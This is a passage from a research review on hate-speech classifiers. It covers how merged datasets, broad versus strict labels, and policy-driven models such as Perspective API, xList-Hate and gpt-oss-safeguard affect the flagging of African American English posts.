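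|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy, Toxic | 39.2% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Halevy, Hate | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Bourgeade, Davidson hate | 25.6% | about 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Bourgeade, Founta hate | 7.2% | about 0.64 | 0.70 |

Without the offensive and abusive tweets, and allowing for its rarity, hate speech looks about as learnable as toxicity. Much of the difficulty in Halevy's Hate dataset therefore seems to come from separating hate from other offensive language. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, which may explain some of the improvement.

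This still doesn't settle whether the task is hard or the labels are inconsistent. Annotators are most likely to contradict each other on tweets that lie between hateful and offensive, so dropping offensive tweets removes both difficult cases and disputed labels. Merging the two cleaned datasets lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 by less than two points on Davidson and less than half a point on Founta, which suggests that the two sources agree fairly well on clear cases. But classifiers trained on the merged data did badly on Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets, which supply a large part of the positives in Hate. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on these tweets was 0.52, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on Waseem and Hovy's own data.

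A shortage of hateful tweets is the least likely of the three causes, since BERT had about 7,000 to train on. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, trained BERTweet, a model built for Twitter, on a merged collection of 58,213 tweets and then on a sample of 5,290, half of them hateful. Its average macro-F1 was 70.1 with the full collection and 68.6 with the sample, so about 2,600 hateful tweets were enough to nearly match the full collection. In the same comparison with a different model and only 1,146 tweets, the score fell further, from 70.7 to 64.0.

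The balance between classes during training may matter more than the number of positives. Swamy and colleagues found that adding many non-abusive tweets to make a dataset more realistic can hurt a classifier's performance on other datasets. A developer can compensate by weighting errors on the rare class more heavily during training, as Chapagain (2025) did with a large merged dataset in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*. This helps a classifier that flags too little, but false alarms will still outnumber correct flags if hate is rare enough.

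A few experiments could separate these causes:

- Remove toxic tweets from Toxic at random until only 7.0% of the rest are positive, which leaves about 88,000 tweets, and cut Hate at random to the same size without changing its share of positives. If F1 on the reduced Toxic falls to about 0.69 or lower, rarity and scarcity are responsible for that part of the drop. Whatever gap remains comes from the strict label.
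- Train and test both datasets at the same share of positives. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) did this for a different question, resampling its datasets to 30% hate.
- Train on Hate with and without the offensive and abusive tweets, using the same model each time, and report the results for each source.
- Have one team relabel several thousand tweets from all the sources under a single strict definition. Train one classifier on the old labels and one on the new labels for the same tweets, and test both on new labels for other tweets. A large improvement would mean that inconsistent labels were a major cause.

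The relabelling experiment is the most expensive, but without it nobody can say whether more consistent annotation would make strict labels learnable.

### Disparity between dialects

BERT predicted "toxic" for AAE tweets 2.85 times as often as for SAE tweets, and "hate" 1.23 times as often. The published rates imply that it flagged about 95% of AAE tweets and 33% of SAE tweets in Toxic, and about 7% and 6% in Hate. The AAE tweets in these datasets were mostly collected through keyword searches, so an ordinary AAE speaker would not see 95% of their posts flagged, but the difference between the two labels is still very large.

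Most of the gap between AAE and SAE tweets was already in the human labels. In Toxic, annotators had labelled 94% of the AAE tweets and 36% of the SAE tweets as toxic, a ratio of 2.6. In Hate, they had labelled 8% of the AAE tweets and 7% of the SAE tweets as hate, a ratio of 1.1. BERT's predictions widened both gaps slightly.

Halevy and colleagues do not regard the ratio of 1.23 as a good result. They write that the Hate dataset is not very informative about bias against AAE because the classifiers struggle with rare positives and inconsistent definitions. BERT missed 52% of the hateful AAE tweets and 53% of the hateful SAE tweets, and over 40% of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. A classifier can treat the dialects similarly because it is bad at the task. For example, one that flagged 7% of tweets at random would have a perfect ratio of 1.

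The ratio was also unstable in their other classifiers. BERT with explanation regularisation had a ratio of 1.89 on Hate, with a standard deviation of 0.95 between training runs. The ensemble with a specialist for AAE had a ratio of 0.45, so it flagged AAE less than half as often as SAE. It also missed 80% of the hateful AAE tweets, some of which were presumably aimed at Black users.

Only 12 of the 3,360 tweets from Waseem and Hovy are in AAE, so adding them raises the share of SAE tweets labelled hateful and leaves the share for AAE almost unchanged. Based on the published counts, the ratio in the human labels would be between 1.6 and 1.8 without these tweets, instead of about 1.1. The tweets have little effect on Toxic, which has six times as many positives. The strict label thus appears fair partly because the merged dataset includes thousands of racist and sexist SAE tweets from this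 source but not the harmless ones.

Strict labels do not reliably produce a small disparity elsewhere, either. In the 2019 audit by Davidson and colleagues, classifiers trained on the Davidson or the Founta data alone had a much wider gap for "hate" than 1.23.

Merging did not remove the bias for the broad label either. The ratio on Toxic was lower than on the Founta data alone, but BERT's false positive rate for AAE rose from 23% to 30%. Both rates are based on at most a few dozen harmless AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues conclude that a larger corpus is not enough to remove the bias.

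### Later merged datasets

Researchers have continued to merge datasets on a much larger scale. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses one collection of about 237,000 texts and another of about 360,000. The later studies described here do not compare dialects, so they offer evidence about whether models can learn from a merged dataset, but not about whether it is fair to AAE speakers.

*MetaHate* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2024) combined 36 datasets into 1.2 million comments, of which 253,000 (20.6%) were labelled as hate. BERT had an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro-F1 of 0.80, but labelling every comment harmless would give an accuracy of 0.79. The published scores imply an F1 of roughly 0.67 for the hateful class. With the error rates from Halevy's Toxic dataset, F1 would be about 0.84 at this share of hateful comments. The rarity of hateful comments therefore explains less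 than half of the gap between 0.67 and 0.89.

MetaHate also shows that the name of a merged label can be misleading. Piot and colleagues define hate speech strictly and say that offensive content doesn't count. Yet they include a dataset labelled for offensive language, because they judged its definition close enough to theirs, along with datasets labelled for toxicity, aggression, cyberbullying and personal attacks. An insult to another Wikipedia editor can therefore count as hate in MetaHate even if it has nothing to do with a group. A developer who trains on MetaHate to get a strict classifier could end up with a fairly broad one.

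Antypas and Camacho-Collados were more careful when they merged 13 datasets into 83,230 tweets, 33% of them hateful. If a dataset distinguished hate from offensive language, they counted only the hate as positive. If it labelled only offence, they counted an offensive tweet as hateful if it was aimed at a group. Their counts for the Davidson data suggest that they dropped its offensive tweets altogether, as Bourgeade and colleagues did. Dropping them would have made the task easier.

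Their best classifier had an average macro-F1 of 70.7 across the separate test sets, compared with 61.0 for the same model trained on the best single dataset. Size was not the only reason, because a sample drawn from all the datasets still scored 64.0 when it was as small as the best single one. Variety therefore seems to help, even though the definitions differ. However, the merged classifier did much better on some test sets than on others, scoring 89.4 on the Davidson tweets and only 59.1 on the Founta tweets.

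One example is encouraging for AAE, though only an anecdote. A classifier trained on HateXplain alone labelled a birthday greeting sexist because the greeting called a friend two sexist names, while one trained on the merged datasets labelled it harmless. Merging may help if one dataset contains friendly uses of a word that another always marks as abuse, but it won't help if annotators in all the datasets misread the same usage.

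In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 14 languages. They counted only hate labels as positive and, where they had enough data, used equal numbers of hateful and other texts. Llama-3-8B had macro-F1 scores between 75 and 96 when trained and tested on the same language. The highest score was for English, for which they sampled from a merged collection of about 360,000 texts.

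A macro-F1 of 96 suggests that a modern model can learn a strict label from merged data if the classes are balanced, but the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. The sources in a merged collection differ in topic and in their share of hate, so a model can score well partly by recognising which source a text came from.

Merging all 14 languages into one training set raised the score for Spanish from 90 to 95 but lowered Persian from 80 to 64 and Malay from 78 to 62. Persian and Malay had relatively few hateful examples, but giving every language the same number of examples barely helped them. Persian rose to 83 when the model trained only on a group of languages that had transferred well to one another. Performance on a small AAE dataset might fall in the same way if it were merged into a large SAE collection, although Bokaei and colleagues did not test dialects.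 They also warn that annotation practices still differ between their datasets, even after they reduced the labels to hate and non-hate.

### The case for a broad label

Broad labels give a classifier more examples to learn from. Halevy's sources contain about six times as many toxic tweets as hateful ones. With broad labels, a classifier trained on one dataset also often works on another. Swamy and colleagues trained BERT on the Davidson data with a broad label, and it had a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the Founta data, almost as high as a classifier trained on Founta itself. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments caught 94% of Founta's abusive tweets.

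A broad label also covers abuse that a strict one leaves out, such as repeated threats to a stranger, which can do serious harm without mentioning race or religion. Piot and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content, because people remain exposed to what was missed. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to prefer a broad label.

For AAE speakers, though, the ease of learning is part of the problem. Bourgeade and colleagues cite earlier work which found that toxicity, abuse and offensiveness generalise more easily than hate speech because they depend more on particular words. A classifier that relies on swear words will do well on many datasets but also flag a lot of friendly AAE. It can miss real abuse too. The Wikipedia classifier that caught nearly all of Founta's abusive tweets was poorly suited to detecting sexist and racist ones.

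More labelled data does not always help either. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public classifiers on random tweets from eight languages and four countries. Performance had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data for a language or country, but it correlated strongly (0.76) with how well the groups targeted in the datasets matched those targeted on Twitter. With only 12 languages and countries, this is suggestive at best, but it gives little support to collecting more toxic tweets of the same kind.

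### The case for a strict label

The main argument for a strict label is that it restricts less speech. People swear to joke, complain or show affection, and a platform that removes everything offensive will remove much of this too. Swamy and colleagues describe a trade-off, since strict moderation can limit the speech of well-meaning people but lenient moderation can help abusers. Strict moderation here means banning more, so it corresponds to a broad label. Since annotators apply broad labels to AAE so often, a large share of the harmless posts removed would come from its speakers.

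A strict label can also match an actual rule. Tonneau and colleagues note that most social media platforms prohibit hate speech, whereas few people would want a law against being rude. But *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration* (Fillies and Paschke, 2025) points out that platforms, legal systems and institutions use different, overlapping definitions. A dataset labelled under one definition may not fit another, and merging several strict datasets can produce a label that matches none of their rules. Platforms also have rules against harassment, which a hate-speech label does not cover.

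Hate speech is much rarer on Twitter than in any of these datasets. Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label each of 240,000 random tweets under one detailed guideline, and only 0.7% on average were hateful. At that rate, only about one in eight tweets flagged by a classifier with BERT's error rates on Halevy's Hate dataset would actually be hateful.

The public classifiers in *HateDay* did poorly, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above others) of 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Annotators agreed unanimously on 93.4% of the tweets, so inconsistent test labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results. Offensive but not hateful tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In the English and US samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

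A strict label therefore protects AAE speakers only if the classifier can tell hate from swearing. If it can't, it will still flag friendly posts that nobody labelled as hate. Tonneau and colleagues did not measure this for AAE, but they consider public classifiers too unreliable to remove posts automatically. They found that catching more than 80% of hate speech would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets.

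A platform with human reviewers could use a broad classifier to select posts for review and a strict rule to decide which ones to remove. Fewer AAE speakers would lose posts over a swear word. But if the classifier behaved as BERT did on Toxic, reviewers would see AAE posts nearly three times as often as SAE posts, and they would need to understand the dialect to clear them.

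## New datasets and systems that separate the definition from the label

A platform needs two definitions if it selects posts with a broad label and removes them under a strict one, but a classifier trained on fixed labels learns only one. Some newer datasets and systems let the user choose the definition, either by recording detailed judgements that can be combined later or by taking a written policy as input. This makes the definition easier to change, but there is very little evidence about how it affects posts in African American English (AAE).

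### Perspective API's single definition

Jigsaw's Perspective API is the best-known classifier with a fixed definition. Since 2017 it has given websites and researchers a free toxicity score between 0 and 1 for any short text, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool. They point out that the annotators' instructions required only one of these two conditions. A friendly post with a swear word could therefore count as toxic because it is rude, even if it would not make anyone leave.

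Users choose their own threshold for the toxicity score, often 0.7. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the text is, so raising the threshold does not make the score a measure of hate speech, although some researchers have used it as one.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags AAE disproportionately. Outsiders cannot establish why, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they labelled the data.

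Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Scores from different years were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a later version to rescore a set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a related benchmark also changed. Researchers will not be able to repeat such checks after the service closes.

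Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. The archive has no scores from earlier versions of Perspective or for new texts. To find out whether a successor flags AAE less often than Perspective did, researchers should score their AAE test posts with Perspective before the end of December. Only people who already have access can do this, because Jigsaw stopped handling new requests in February.

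### A continuous score from ten questions

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) introduces Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset that lets users set their own threshold for hate speech. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with answers from 11,143 US crowdworkers to ten questions about them. The questions cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech. Most questions have five possible answers.

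A statistical model combines the answers into one score per comment:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that an annotator gives answer $k$, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of the next milder answer. The comment's score is $\theta$. The term $\delta$ is larger for questions about extreme content, such as genocide, and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer $k$. The annotator's severity is $\alpha$. In this model, a severe annotator is one who is less likely to call something hateful.

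Suppose a yes-or-no question has $\delta$ and $\tau$ both at zero, and a comment has a score of 0.5. An annotator with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1.5 and answers "yes" 82% of the time. An annotator with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −0.5 and answers "yes" 38% of the time. The model can estimate differences in severity because the annotators' work overlaps. Each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set.

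As a rough guide, Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* treats scores above 0.5 as hate speech, scores below −1 as supportive speech or counterspeech, and anything in between as neutral or ambiguous. In *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion thread on the same site, one of the dataset's creators gives the scores of two comments. "White people are trash" scored 0.46, based on 40 answers from four annotators, and "that kenyan girl is gorgeous" scored −4.28. The creator calls 0.46 mild hate speech, although it is just below the card's cut-off.

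The next table applies two thresholds to these comments and others with invented scores. The AAE post is the earlier example, "My b\*tches stay late but I love them."

| Comment | Score | Flagged at a threshold of 0 | Flagged at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that kenyan girl is gorgeous" | −4.28 | No | No |
| AAE post, if annotators understand it | −0.8 | No | No |
| AAE post, if annotators misread it | 0.3 | Yes | No |
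| "white people are trash" | 0.46 | Yes | No |
| A claim that immigrants are stupid | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| A call for violence against Muslims | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 changes the definition from fairly broad to strict without any relabelling. The misread AAE post is then no longer labelled hate speech, but neither is the insult to immigrants. If annotators understood the AAE post, a threshold of 0 would label the insult as hate speech but not the post.

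The severity adjustment removes only an annotator's general tendency to flag more or less than others. Like a majority vote, it does not correct a misreading that most annotators share. If all of them misread the AAE post in a way that adds 1.1 to the right-hand side of the equation, the model attributes the extra 1.1 to the post itself, because the equation has no term for dialect. It then estimates the post's score as 0.3 instead of −0.8.

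Two features of the dataset could affect AAE in opposite directions. The researchers oversampled comments that seemed hateful or supportive but didn't exclude any because of their wording, so everyday AAE was more likely to be included than in the Davidson data. However, annotators appear to have seen known slurs marked in the text, which might have made them more suspicious of reclaimed ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how these scores treat AAE. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, studied how annotators' race relates to their ratings of comments about people of colour. White annotators' ratings were higher, and the two groups responded to different language, but both effects were small. The study did not examine the writers' dialect. A first test for AAE would take little work, because the public release includes the texts of 39,565 comments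 and researchers could run Blodgett's dialect model on them.

Kennedy and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to predict the ten answers and converted its predictions into a score. This score had a correlation of 0.843 with the score from human answers, compared with 0.839 when RoBERTa predicted the score directly and 0.655 for Jigsaw's toxicity score. Predicting the separate answers makes the score easier to explain but hardly more accurate.

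Paying 11,143 annotators $7 each to answer the ten questions cost about $78,000. Language models are cheaper, but they rate comments differently from people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human annotator. The severity term can correct for a model's general severity, but not for severity that varies by target group, which was common. Less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily than their general severity would predict, while more capable models mostly flagged them less readily than predicted.

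### xList-Hate's checklist

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, use a language model from the start. It answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text:

1. Does it target a person or group because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or hostile towards them?
3. Does it use a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the target?
5. Does it blame the target for society's problems?
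6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, rather than quote or mock it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

Each question goes into a separate prompt with an explanation and some examples, and no prompt asks whether the text is hate speech. Using separate prompts avoids a problem that Sachdeva and Boudol found when one prompt contained several questions, where reversing their order changed some models' answers considerably.

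A decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label. It might first check whether the text targets a protected group, then whether it is hostile. The tree learns these steps from an existing dataset's labels, so a new definition still requires labelled examples. But the language model's answers can stay the same, and retraining the tree takes almost no computing time.

Girón and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on four others. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares the checklist with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the language model directly on the labels. The figures are averages over eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, calculated from the published scores. Stormfront is a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum.

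| Training data | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: fine-tuning | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: fine-tuning | Models that did better on other datasets with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 5 of 8 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3 of 8 |

Fine-tuning did better on unseen datasets in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust because its performance falls less, or even rises, on other datasets, though it starts from a lower level. Their measure divides the AUC on other datasets by the AUC on the original one, so a low original AUC raises the score. The highest score, 194%, is for DeBERTa, a small model whose average AUC on the other datasets was 0.29, well below chance.

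In almost every comparison using language models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist scored higher than simply asking the model whether a text is hate speech, by up to 0.20 on HateXplain. Some of that gain may come from the explanations, the examples and the labels used to train the tree, none of which were available when the model was asked directly.

One advantage of the design for AAE is that the tree receives only ten answers and never the words, so it cannot learn that "bruh" is a sign of hate. Bias can still enter through the answers, for example if the language model counts every use of the n-word variant as a slur. If the training labels also treat slurs as hateful whoever uses them, the tree will learn to weight that answer heavily. Girón and colleagues report their main results by model and dataset, not by dialect, and there seems to be no other test of the method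 on AAE.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Giving a classifier the definition each time it runs separates the definition from the label more directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that work this way. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy before answering. The developer can change the definition by editing the policy.

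*Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two policies that show how much this can matter for AAE. The permissive one removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic, and it allows slurs used without that intent. The restrictive one removes any slur or derogatory language "regardless of intent". The post about late friends stays up under the permissive policy but comes down under the restrictive one, even if the classifier handles AAE perfectly. In that case the disparity comes from the policy, so better labels or a better model would not remove it.

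OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models had to apply several policies to each text. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got every policy right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, because one mistake makes the whole text count as wrong. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

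OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models, and that the models may be too slow to check everything on a platform. Its only fairness test, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. The larger model scored 93% on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, up from 87% before its safety training. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison of the models' performance across dialects.

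### The 2026 evaluation of structured decision models

Structured decision models are a cheaper alternative. Given a text, a question, a list of permitted answers and, optionally, a definition, they return one of the answers with a score for each. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues compared six configurations of such models with other classifiers on four datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the systems, all with the dataset's definition in the prompt. Dynamic is a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers.

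| System | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, a commercial language model | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Jev, a structured decision model | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Decider, a structured decision model | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

No system was best on every dataset. Jev came close to GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at about 3% of the cost ($0.033 per thousand texts against $1.18). DistilBERT, a small classifier trained in the ordinary way, had a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 when tested on the same dataset it was trained on. But when trained on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored only 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck. A platform with no labels under its own policy would therefore do much better to start with a classifier that takes the policy as input than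 with one trained on someone else's labels.

A model may not follow a definition even when it is given one. Adding the definition lowered agreement with the labels as often as it raised it. Even CoPE, whose developers trained it for this task, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition. The labels may be part of the problem. But on HateXplain, which separates hateful posts from offensive ones, GPT-6 Sol called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. If it does the same with swearing in AAE, a strict policy will protect AAE speakers less than its wording suggests.

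Like xList-Hate, Paschalides and colleagues split each definition into separate questions, but they combined the answers with a fixed rule. For three of the datasets, a text counted as hateful only if it targeted people because of their identity and was abusive. Across all the datasets except HateCheck, splitting significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11, and on HateCheck it never helped. The prompts contained the same definition with and without splitting, so this is a fairer test of splitting than xList-Hate's comparison with a plain question.

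Splitting the question did help in some cases. One small model had called almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech hateful. Splitting removed 1,255 of its false alarms, and in 96% of those the model still found abuse but no attack on a group. A friendly AAE post full of swear words could avoid being flagged in the same way. But splitting can also make a model miss real hate. On HateCheck, it cut the share of hateful texts that Decider caught from 76% to 17%. The published results compare only models and datasets, so the effect on AAE remains unknown.

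### An audit of reclaimed slurs

The closest evidence on AAE comes from *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026). It tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the research institute AllenAI, with Perspective as a baseline. The test set contains the 100 n-word posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and 100 posts for each of two other slurs. Members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

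None of the systems reliably matched the community's judgement, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general models. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to new instructions. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

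This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by adding an exception for reclaimed words to the policy, but the test is hard. Of the 100 posts with the n-word or a variant, 44 come from Dynamic, whose texts were written to fool classifiers. Black annotators also disagreed a great deal about whether to report such posts, so no system could match all of them. Some systems were also scored indirectly. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for instance, only marks a text as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted every "unsafe" as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even though the model might have flagged the post for something else.

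Reclaimed slurs are only a small part of AAE, and the audit does not cover the habitual "be" or phrases such as "his ass". It also leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard and the structured decision models.

### Testing after a change of policy

A few hundred labelled examples may help a classifier more than a longer definition. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, leave the policy and the classifier unchanged and add a short list of rules. A second language model drafts the rules from the classifier's mistakes on 240 to 480 labelled examples. The classifier checks exceptions, such as quoted or harmless uses, before the rules for violations. The method keeps a rule if it corrects mistakes without changing too many correct decisions.

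Badhe and Tiwari's method raised macro-F1 by 4 to 11 points on two hate-speech datasets and one dataset of legal contracts. It also lowered false positive rates for protected subgroups by up to 24 points. But those subgroups are not AAE speakers, and the method judges each rule by the datasets' original labels, so a misreading of AAE in those labels could become a rule. Using the method for AAE would require examples labelled by people who know the dialect.

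Test labels also go out of date when the policy changes. If a platform replaced the restrictive policy from *Alignment Inertia* with the permissive one, flagging the post about late friends would go from being correct to being a false positive. The platform would need no new training data, but AAE speakers would have to relabel its test posts under the new policy before anyone could calculate a false positive rate.
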